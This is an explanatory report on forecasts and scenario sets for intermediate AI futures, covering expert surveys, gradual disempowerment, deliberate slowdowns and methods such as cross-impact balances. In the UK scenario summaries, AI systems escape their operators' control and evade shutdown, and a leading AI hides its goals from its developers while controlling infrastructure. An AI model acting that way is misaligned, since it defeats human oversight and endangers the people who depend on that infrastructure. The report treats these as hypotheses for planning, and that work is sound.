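- 16.1 per cent is disagreement between economists about growth in the same scenario.
- 4.9 per cent is each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will come about.
- 0.3 per cent is disagreement between economists about which scenario will come about.

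Only the second and fourth parts measure disagreement, and the second is about fifty times larger, so the economists in the survey disagree far more about how AI will affect growth than about how fast AI will improve. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects makes up as much as 39.7 per cent of the variance.

The scenario shares are small because these economists think that even superb AI would add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. The small shares do not show that AI progress hardly matters. In the calculation, which merges the slow and moderate scenarios, a rapid scenario with probability *p* that raises expected growth by *d* percentage points adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance. If *p* is 0.14 and *d* is 1, that is 0.12, or about 5 per cent of the total variance of 1.494² = 2.23. If the economists had expected rapid progress to raise growth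 by ten points, the choice of scenario would have added 12 to the variance and accounted for about 85 per cent of it.

Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may have different machines in mind, for example if one doubts that robots will keep up with software. Some of the 16.1 per cent could then be disagreement about AI. They think this effect is small, because most economists who departed from the scenario descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in AI's cognitive abilities than in robotics.

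### How large will AI's impact be by 2040?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the panel can show how opinions change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the April and May 2026 round, which included a question about AI's impact on society by 2040.

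Panellists forecast AI's impact on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card; Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of human beings. On average, experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of reaching Level 8 but no higher by 2040, 24 per cent for Level 9 and 11 per cent for Level 10, which leaves 30 per cent for Level 7 or below. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

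If we add Levels 8 and 9 together, experts see a 59 per cent chance of very large effects that fall short of the most extreme level. But the scale measures the size of an effect regardless of whether it is good, so a pandemic that an AI system helped to create could belong at Level 9. The 59 per cent is therefore not quite the probability of an intermediate future.

In the nine months after the panel first answered the question, the average level forecast by people who took part both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most individuals barely changed their forecasts, though, and 11 per cent of participants lowered theirs by more than one level.

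Answers about whether the effects will be good were mixed, as the definition of an intermediate future would suggest. Among experts, 57.5 per cent expect AI's overall impact on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 42 per cent of the public. About 73 per cent of the experts think AI will make people better at solving problems, and 68 per cent think it will make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

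The panel's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. Assuming AGI does arrive, the median date was 2050, with only a 25 per cent chance by 2039. So most of these experts were probably picturing a world before AGI when they made their 2040 forecasts, and those forecasts are of little use for judging what would come after it.

Such numbers are easy to misread, as a dispute over an earlier LEAP question shows. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match in 2030. The average expert answered 28 per cent for slow and 23 per cent for rapid. The institute reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, although the figure was a forecast of the share of panellists who would choose that scenario.

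Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both would give 23 per cent as the expected share of votes for the rapid scenario, although the first thinks it has no chance of happening. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to describe the answers as expected shares of the panel. One of the researchers defended the question itself, because a later vote lets the institute score forecasts about a vague matter.

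The critics also thought the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and left no option for people who expected AI to stall. The researcher replied that "best match" covers outcomes beyond either end, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. He added that the question was never meant to capture extreme possibilities. That is a fair defence, but it means nobody can use the answers to estimate how likely the extremes are. The economists in the study by Karger and colleagues gave a probability for each scenario, so the complaint about vote shares applies less to their 14 per cent figure, though the complaint about missing options applies fully.

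### When the average is a view nobody holds

An average forecast can look intermediate even if hardly anyone expects an intermediate result. This happened when the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign-policy experts about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses from April to June 2026, 237 of them complete, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to show whether they expected two or three actors, or dozens, to be able to build the most advanced AI.

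In the sample, 46 per cent expected a few actors and 54 per cent expected many. Only 10 per cent chose a score between 40 and 60, about half the share that an even spread along the scale would give. If half of a group answers 15 and the other half answers 85, the mean is 50, but a planner who prepares for 50 is preparing for an outcome that nobody in the group expects. CFR suggests that one camp thinks better AI will keep requiring enormous amounts of data and computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs that make it cheap.

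Respondents agreed more about governance. Over 80 per cent expected countries' rules for AI to be more fragmented than coherent, and only 5 per cent thought domestic institutions would keep pace with the technology. The respondents were mostly members or contacts of CFR. Of those who gave a location, 84 per cent lived in North America, and two-fifths of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Age seems to matter, since 61 per cent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected advanced AI to stay in a few hands, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

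### Is the middle a passage to an extreme?

Suppose the world reaches an intermediate future in 2035 and then has a 3 per cent chance each year of moving to one of the extremes. The chance that it is still in between is 0.97¹⁰, or 74 per cent, after ten years, and 22 per cent after fifty. A forecast could therefore be right about 2040 but be of little use for predicting 2085. For an intermediate world to last, the yearly chance of leaving it has to be very low or fall over time.

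One reason to think it won't be low is that AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a spectrum. At one end, companies such as Anthropic, which Amodei runs, have for years used AI for routine jobs like writing code to filter data. At the other end, AI systems would build their own successors without any human involvement or understanding, which he says AI can't do yet but may be able to do soon. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reported that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer.

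Arithmetic shows why this could make an intermediate period short. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation halves the time needed for the one after it. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, never exceeds 24, however many generations follow. Now suppose that 3 of the first 12 months are spent on training runs and experiments that AI cannot shorten. Only the other 9 months shrink, so every generation takes at least 3 months and the total grows without limit. Change would still be very fast by ordinary standards, but people would have some time to respond to each new system. How much time would depend on the length of the fixed part.

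In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the possibility seriously but doubt that current tests show how close it is. Most of those tests use easily checked tasks, and Kapoor and his colleagues see a growing gap between these and open-ended work. In their first trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. This is decent evidence about the systems tested, but AI is improving so quickly that the result may not hold for long. The team plans to repeat the trial regularly.

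Competition also makes intermediate outcomes harder to sustain. A company that stops at a comfortable level of AI may lose customers and staff to one that carries on, and governments have similar worries about each other. Amodei argues against stopping partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. His answer to the commercial pressure is a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices because good researchers prefer to work at responsible firms. He says he has seen this many times in recruitment. It is less clear that it would work for something as costly as staying behind for years. The split among the CFR respondents also matters, because three developers could agree to hold back much more easily than thirty.

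The third route, gradual disempowerment, needs no sudden jump in capability. The name comes from a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as a slow loss of human influence over three connected systems. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make business decisions. In culture, AI produces a growing share of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, the state comes to run efficiently on AI and has little need for citizens to take part. Institutions slowly stop serving people, and eventually nobody can reverse the process.

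A society whose people were being disempowered by AI might look like a successful intermediate future for decades. Courts and elections would continue, and incomes could rise. The argument for this risk assumes that institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once a government could manage without people in those roles, elections would give voters less influence. The argument is hard to test because early disempowerment would look much like ordinary delegation. For example, a hospital that lets AI schedule its operations may not have lost anything important.

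### Does slow diffusion keep change manageable?

The best-known case for a long intermediate period is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect its largest effects to arrive over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

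Like Sarma and colleagues, they separate new capabilities from their use in the economy, but they add a stage in between, the development of useful products. Each stage has its own speed limit. People and organisations would stay in charge, and controlling AI would be a growing part of many jobs. The claims handler in the opening example, who has forty AI agents, has roughly this kind of job.

Suppose, for example, that a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test and approve. If AI cut discovery to a day, patients would still wait eight years, and the whole process would be only about a third shorter. Kapoor and colleagues accept that clinical trials delay new drugs, but say the analysis should start there. They ask whether regulators could test drugs faster without making them less safe, which would speed up change deliberately and keep people in charge of it.

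The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. They don't claim that this outcome would last for ever, and say they don't know what would come afterwards. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Their view is also not a compromise with forecasts of rapid takeover such as *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between the two is hard to find.

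One reply is that the speed limits come from people, whom good enough AI could replace. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole debate comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AI systems. If it will, a company would no longer have to wait for its managers to learn how to use AI. But some delays don't come from a lack of skill. A trial that checks whether a drug is safe over five years takes five years, and a legislature may be slow because its members disagree. Rivalry could still reduce these delays, since a firm or country that removes its own checks might gain an advantage over the rest.

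Gradual disempowerment is a harder objection for the normal-technology view, because fifty years of small changes in the same direction can have the same result as five years of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that slow change gives people time to notice the problem and strengthen their institutions. That works if people can still change course when they notice. The claims handler is in control of her forty agents if she can understand their work and reject it, but her control is only formal if she approves everything because she has no time to read it.

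### Would people put up with a smooth path?

Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He examines two such scenarios, the one by Kulveit and colleagues and another by Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms slowly build to a collapse. Both include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as one failing institution weakening another, but he says they include little of the opposite kind, in which people see what is happening and organise against it.

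His historical examples of such resistance include the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Like Kinder, he thinks that highly trained workers may find it easier to organise. But workers and firms that depend on AI could form a bloc to defend it. Countries will also react differently, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and traditions, so the world may not follow a single path.

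Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society caused by people expecting superhuman AI, whether or not it ever arrives. Voters who believe such AI is two years away might elect a government that bans it, and their expectation would then have prevented its arrival. A social singularity is an extreme case of the reactions to forecasts discussed earlier.

Upheaval of this kind could keep the world in an intermediate state by stopping a slide towards disempowerment. It could also end that state, for example through a civil war or a government that uses a crisis to take permanent control. Jedlička accepts both possibilities and gives no probabilities. He also allows that events might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He argues against forecasts of smooth disempowerment, but his argument applies equally to any forecast in which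 AI spreads and institutions adapt without upheaval.

The historical evidence that resistance works is weaker than it may seem. The direct effect of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived, and mechanisation continued. Supporters of the disempowerment argument can also reply that AI changes the balance of power. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. If AI can do their work, and AI-equipped police can control the streets, people may lose their leverage before they try to use it. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues assume something like this when they expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to hold off a revolution. So the timing of resistance may matter as much as its strength, and resistance would have the best chance while AI still depends on many human workers.

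### Slowing down on purpose

An intermediate period could also last longer because people decide to slow AI down. Anthropic took a small step of this kind in November 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The company said no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

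The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has a much less favourable estimate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The two judgements are compatible. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over a competitor, so the delay may be a real sacrifice for one company and still make very little difference to when the world gets dangerous AI.

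Anthropic will also try a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about 4 weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty and are best read as a comparison between policies.

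Some critics find such delays almost pointless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop. If the most dangerous AI were six generations away, a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

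Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, that AI will bring great benefits, and that careful choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reaching that level of safety would take many years of slower progress. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he argues that a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement. He argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

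On either view, the length of the intermediate period would depend on whether governments and companies kept choosing restraint as AI became more useful and breaking the agreement became more tempting. They would also need to use the time gained. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can be valuable, but they want much more effort to go into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a city that can restore its water supply within a day of a cyberattack is safer whenever the attack comes.

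## How are sets of AI scenarios built?

A set of scenarios helps planners prepare for several futures when they cannot agree which one is coming. To build a set, researchers choose a few critical uncertainties, combine their possible outcomes, and write a story for each of a handful of combinations. The hard part is deciding which of the many combinations to keep.

The strategist Herman Kahn began using scenarios at RAND in the 1950s to study how nuclear wars might start and unfold. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causes and decision points. Pierre Wack and his colleagues made the method famous at the oil company Shell. As Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi recount in *Polyscene* (2026), Shell's planners wrote a set of scenarios in the early 1970s. In some, producer countries restricted the supply of oil, and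 in one there was no crisis and growth continued. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already worked through such a disruption, though one success does not show how often the method helps.

### The two-axis workshop

Most organisations build scenarios in a workshop with a small group of experts. The city council from the earlier example, which is deciding whether to build a training college, could run one like this:

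1. *Question.* The participants agree on the decision and the date. Should the city build a college for displaced office workers, given what office work may look like in 2035?
2. *Driving forces.* They list whatever could affect the answer, such as AI's abilities, how fast local employers adopt it, whether it replaces staff or assists them, national benefit rules and the age of the workforce.
3. *Critical uncertainties.* They rate each force for importance and uncertainty. The ageing of the workforce is important but easy to predict, so it goes into every story. The speed of adoption and the effect on staff rate highly on both counts.
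4. *Axes.* They draw each of these two uncertainties as a line with an extreme at either end, and cross the lines to make four boxes.
5. *Stories.* They write an account of how the city gets from today to each box.
6. *Implications.* They ask what the council would wish it had done in each story, and what early signs would show that the story was coming true.

| | AI mostly assists staff | AI mostly replaces staff |
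|---|---|---|
| Employers adopt AI slowly | Few people need retraining, and the college is half empty | One large office closes every year or two, and its staff fill the college |
| Employers adopt AI fast | Clerks keep their jobs but need a short course every year | Thousands lose their jobs before the college opens |

A permanent college suits only one of the four boxes. Short courses in rented rooms would be useful in at least three, but the council had originally considered only whether to build the college. A workshop can be worthwhile even if none of its stories comes true, because participants can find options that nobody had considered.

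The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) has the same structure. It combines two variables, the pace of AI progress and the development of workers' skills, to get four scenarios for 2030. In "Supercharged Progress", for example, AI advances exponentially and many workers are ready to use it.

In the planning literature that Abdelwahed and colleagues review, a scenario should be plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge the organisation's expectations. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure rather than be variations on one base case.

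Two axes make a set easy to remember, but they leave a lot out. If the council had found six critical uncertainties with two outcomes each, there would be 64 combinations, 16 in each of the four boxes. The box "Fast adoption, AI replaces staff" would include futures with generous unemployment benefits and futures with none. Whoever writes the story for a box picks one of its 16 combinations, perhaps without noticing.

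Four equal boxes also hide correlations between the two factors. Suppose fast and slow adoption are equally likely, and AI is equally likely to replace or assist staff. If the two factors are independent, each box has a 25 per cent chance. But if 80 per cent of the probability falls on fast adoption with replacement or slow adoption with assistance, those two boxes have a 40 per cent chance each and the other two have 10 per cent each. Defenders of the method can fairly reply that a 10 per cent chance may still be worth preparing for, but the participants should know that the case is unlikely.

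### Checking which combinations fit together

Morphological analysis can handle more than two factors. Analysts list the possible states of every factor, compare the states in pairs, and remove any combination that contains an impossible pair. Three factors with two states each are enough to show how it works:

- AI progress is slow or fast.
- Adoption is low or high.
- Job displacement is low or high.

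Three factors (AI progress, adoption and worker displacement) with two possible values each give 2³ = 8 combinations. AI cannot displace many workers if hardly any employers use it, so the analyst rules out low adoption with high displacement, which leaves six combinations. Suppose the analyst also decides that employers will always adopt fast-improving AI. Ruling out fast progress with low adoption then removes one more combination, leaving five.

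The first rule is nearly a matter of logic, but the second is a debatable forecast. It removes the combination of fast progress, low adoption and little job displacement, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect when they argue that AI will spread slowly. One doubtful rule can therefore exclude an important intermediate future before any scenarios are written. Analysts should publish their rules so that others can object to them.

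In cross-impact balances, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders the states of the others, instead of giving a yes or no for each pair. In this simplified version with invented scores, a positive score means a push towards fast or high, and a negative score means a push towards slow or low.

| If this is the case | Push on progress | Push on adoption | Push on displacement |
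|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | | +2 | +1 |
| Progress is slow | | −2 | −1 |
| Adoption is high | +1 | | +2 |
| Adoption is low | −1 | | −2 |
| Displacement is high | 0 | −1 | |
| Displacement is low | 0 | +1 | |

To test a combination, the analyst adds up the pushes on each factor. With fast progress, high adoption and high displacement, the totals are +1 for progress, 2 − 1 = +1 for adoption and 1 + 2 = +3 for displacement. All three are positive, so the factors support one another's states and the combination passes. If displacement is low instead, the push on it is still +3, which contradicts its low state, so the combination fails. Only two of the eight combinations pass, the one with everything high and the one with everything low.

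The result is sensitive to the scores. If fast progress pushed displacement by −3 instead of +1, because AI created more work for people than it took away, the combination with everything high would fail, and fast progress and high adoption with low displacement would pass instead. A combination that fails is unstable, but it could still occur for a while. Employers might take five years to reorganise around a new technology, and a set of scenarios for 2030 may describe that period.

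### The UK's five scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as a quick piece of work for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. With help from more than 70 experts, officials chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI is, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Morphological analysis and a related technique, impact mapping, reduced these to 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. There are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13, so the final set depended heavily on the voters' judgement.

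The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated the set on 15 June 2026. The office made job displacement a sixth uncertainty, because it did not want to confuse how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. It also scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. The ends of the scale are the lowest and highest outcomes that the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a capability of 1 means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. Out of 15,625 possible combinations, the office wrote stories for these five:

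| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

- In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people are still better at open-ended work. Public opposition and legal risk limit its use, economic growth barely rises, and job losses fall mainly on junior staff.
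- In *Open Frontier*, AI has much the same abilities, but models that anyone can download have almost caught up with the best private ones. Businesses adapt them cheaply and become more productive. Criminals and hostile states adapt them too, and a few AI systems escape their operators' control and evade shutdown.
- In *Augmented Growth*, AI can do most tasks that a remote worker can do. Law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most of them, so unemployment stays stable and wages grow as they did in the 2000s. After some dangerous incidents, allied countries agree on safety standards. Many workers lose skills and struggle when their AI systems fail.
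- In *Transformation Economy*, AI has the same abilities, but most firms use it to replace staff. Health care improves, while UK unemployment reaches recession levels and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Two American companies dominate the market, and much of the profit leaves the country.
- In *Take-Off*, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029. Growth returns to the levels of the post-war boom, and unemployment rises above recession levels. The leading AI system has hidden goals, conceals them from its developers, and already controls critical infrastructure.

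Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are clearly intermediate futures. Slow Burn is near the lower boundary, like Aaronson and Barak's AI-Fizzle, although its fake news and AI companions still change people's lives. Take-Off is harder to classify because it fits the definition in 2030, with large benefits, large harms and no global catastrophe, but the office warns that the AI system could later threaten humanity's existence.

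Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but very different effects on jobs. This is a good design choice because the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed disagreed mainly about AI's effects. A set that varied only AI's abilities would miss most of their disagreement.

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It also leaves out any new UK government policy, so that officials can test their own proposals against the scenarios. This makes them unsuitable as forecasts, and in the 2023 edition the office calls it implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. The rule also made the first set gloomy, since the office deliberately left out benign futures. It added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture.

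Another limit is that the five scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to more adoption. Whenever capability is 3 or above in the table, adoption is 4 or 5. The office accepts that laws, habits or restricted access could keep adoption of very capable AI low, but none of the scenarios describes such a world. A department that expects slow adoption would have to write its own scenario.

Departments can do this because the office intends the set as a common starting point. The Department of Health and Social Care used only the three scenarios with more capable AI because it mainly wanted to know how the health system would deploy advanced AI, rather than whether such AI would exist. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and other experts to check whether its versions were credible.

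### How two other sets divide up the future

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, use a single axis: how capable the most advanced AI will be. They describe four trajectories:

- *Progress stalls*, and AI in 2030 is roughly as capable as in late 2025. It does some tasks that take people hours, but needs a lot of help and checking.
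- *Progress slows*, and AI becomes a useful assistant for clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- *Progress continues*, and AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month.
- *Progress accelerates*, and AI matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities.

Each trajectory has two variants that break capability down further, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI" for continued progress. Hobbs and colleagues score nine kinds of ability separately, including language, creativity, memory and physical manipulation, so a reader can imagine an AI that excels at research but can't do plumbing. But the trajectories do not differ in who owns AI, how firms use it or who loses work. Two countries could both follow "Progress continues", and one could end up as Augmented Growth and the other as Transformation Economy.

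*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. It arranges them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control the most advanced AI. In "Plateau", for example, AI stops improving much but spreads widely. In one ending, AI is cheap and useful and people have time to adapt, while in the other, hackers remove the safeguards from a powerful open model and use it to attack businesses and local governments. Paired endings are useful because they show how the same early situation can turn out well or badly.

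These two axes only help readers orient themselves, and the Centre for Future Generations says they are not precisely defined. Its staff built the scenarios from nine yes-or-no parameters, chosen from a list of 25. Each parameter has a threshold. For example, "automated AI R&D" means that AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and "clear front-runner" means that one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

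Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations lists four rules for discarding some of them. One rule discards combinations in which the United States and China are in an arms race but AI has not automated AI research, because governments would probably not see AI as a security priority without that automation. Applying the four rules mechanically leaves 210 combinations. The Centre's staff grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, which experts then reviewed, so this set also depended heavily on human judgement.

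The rules are open to challenge. One excludes futures without an international agreement that have both a clear front-runner and an American lead over China of less than a year. That makes sense if the front-runner is American, but the rule also excludes a future where a Chinese developer is two years ahead, because America would then have no lead. European governments might want to consider that future. Another rule drops worlds where powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. The centre says that such worlds are not unlikely, but that misuse matters more for policy.

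The centre deliberately left job loss and the speed of adoption out of its nine parameters, which is the largest omission for anyone studying intermediate futures. It considers them "downstream", meaning that they mostly follow from other factors such as AI's autonomy. Jobs still appear in the stories, but the method does not vary job loss or adoption speed separately.

| | Government Office for Science | Hobbs and colleagues | Centre for Future Generations |
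|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence up to | Early 2026 | October 2025 | April 2025 |
| What varies | Six factors, scored 1 to 5 | AI's capability | Nine yes-or-no parameters |
| Result | Five scenarios | Four trajectories, eight variants | Five scenarios, ten endings |
| Does not vary separately | UK policy | Ownership, adoption, jobs, politics | Adoption, job loss |
| Likelihoods | None | None | None |

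### How quickly do scenario sets go out of date?

AI scenarios can become outdated before they are published. The first UK set appeared about a year and a half after the summit it was written for, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that one or two months of AI development can substantially change the expected course. In software, one of AI's strongest areas, the length of tasks that leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science.

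Within four months, an AI result challenged the lowest capability level for 2030 in the 2026 UK set. At that level, AI systems support scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". On 16 October 2026, an internal Claude model working without human input found the core of a new method for 3-SAT, a famous problem in computer science. Anthropic (October 2026) published the method in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Most researchers had assumed that in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly, which refutes the assumption. OpenAI's AI also refuted it.

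These were part of a wave of AI results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Because AI is unlikely to lose an ability by 2030, the UK's lowest level is already too low for mathematics and theoretical computer science.

It may still be right about most other sciences. A computer can check a proof within hours, so developers can give an AI system fast and reliable feedback on millions of attempts. But a new drug needs years of trials, and an experiment can fail because of a dirty test tube. The Government Office for Science itself doubted that gains in mathematics and coding would carry over easily to forming hypotheses or designing experiments. The October result disproves the claim that AI cannot drive a breakthrough in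 *any* science, but it is only weak evidence about biology or medicine. Anthropic's newest models settled open questions about black holes, which is stronger evidence about theoretical physics, where much of the work is also mathematical.

The lowest level also covers reliability, long open-ended tasks and learning on the job, and a proof gives little evidence about them. In tests, none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, which suggests that AI is still weak at some of this work. So the level combines abilities that have developed at very different speeds. The office lists mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts in its middle trajectory, but leaves it out of the similar list for its slowest trajectory. A revised set of scenarios could score fields with quick, automatic checking separately from fields that depend on experiments.

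The older sets are more out of date. In "Plateau", AI progress has flattened out by late 2026 because data and investment have run short, but this autumn's events contradict that. They also contradict the first of the four OECD trajectories, in which progress stalls at the level of late 2025. A stall could still begin in 2027, but from a much higher level. A planner can use either scenario by moving its starting point.

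The factors have held up better than the descriptions of AI. When the Government Office for Science reviewed its five uncertainties from 2023, it kept them all and separated out job displacement. The scores cannot be compared across editions because the ends of the scale move as AI improves. Open Frontier scores 1 for capability and its 2023 predecessor scored 3, although the AI in Open Frontier is not worse. The office lowered the score to show that the scenario now represents a slowdown.

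### Do experts choose the stories they already know?

A workshop has time for only three to five scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that participants tend to choose futures that feel familiar and to stay too close to their first assumptions, and they say the evidence is mixed on whether scenario planning corrects these biases. Outside reviewers can help. The Centre for Future Generations had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict between the United States and China, but it wrote two endings after experts pointed out that the two countries might instead settle into a long and tense rivalry.

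But reviewers come from a small community. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, and both the Centre for Future Generations and the Government Office for Science thank him for contributing to their scenarios. One line about what robots can do appears word for word in both the OECD's fastest trajectory and the UK's. Sharing work is sensible, but it makes agreement between the sets weaker evidence than agreement between three independent groups would be.

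The UK scores show how a more systematic search could help. The distance between two scenarios can be measured by adding up the differences between their scores. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair, 8 points apart. A world that scores 5 for capability and cooperation, and 1 for access, security, adoption and displacement, is at least 11 points from all five official scenarios. In this world, a few companies have superhuman AI, repeated accidents have made almost everyone afraid to use it, and governments work together to contain it. It also fits several links that the office describes, such as insecure AI reducing adoption and serious incidents encouraging cooperation. This world may be unlikely, but it should at least have been considered for a set designed for variety.

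Polyscene, software by Abdelwahed and colleagues, automates this kind of search. An analyst describes the present situation, the actors and their aims, and the events that could happen, including what each event requires and changes. The program looks for every outcome that a believable chain of events can reach within a set number of steps, and returns one story for each. It does not rank outcomes by likelihood, so it does not put familiar futures ahead of others.

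To illustrate it, the researchers modelled relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021. The six countries form 15 pairs. With up to five events per story, the program found eight outcomes. Across the eight outcomes, five different pairs went to war. Three of those pairs fought within the next five years (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs did.

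Someone picking five pairs at random would have about a 2 per cent chance of including all three real wars. But anyone who followed the news in 2021 could have done much better than chance, and the researchers built the model after the wars had happened. They present the exercise as an illustration rather than a separate test. Some of the program's stories are also strange. In its route to war between Russia and Ukraine, for example, Ukraine asks Iran for support.

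The program can only find outcomes that its users' model allows. In a second case study, on shipping, it could not predict that Maersk would move cargo across Panama by train during a drought, because nobody had included a railway. Allowing more events also produces more outcomes. The war model has 8 outcomes with five events and 11 with seven, including one with two wars that were under way at the same time in June 2025. For AI, an analyst would have to list the possible events without the standard catalogue that exists for conflicts between states. Automation would remove some of the bias in choosing stories, but not any bias in the model.

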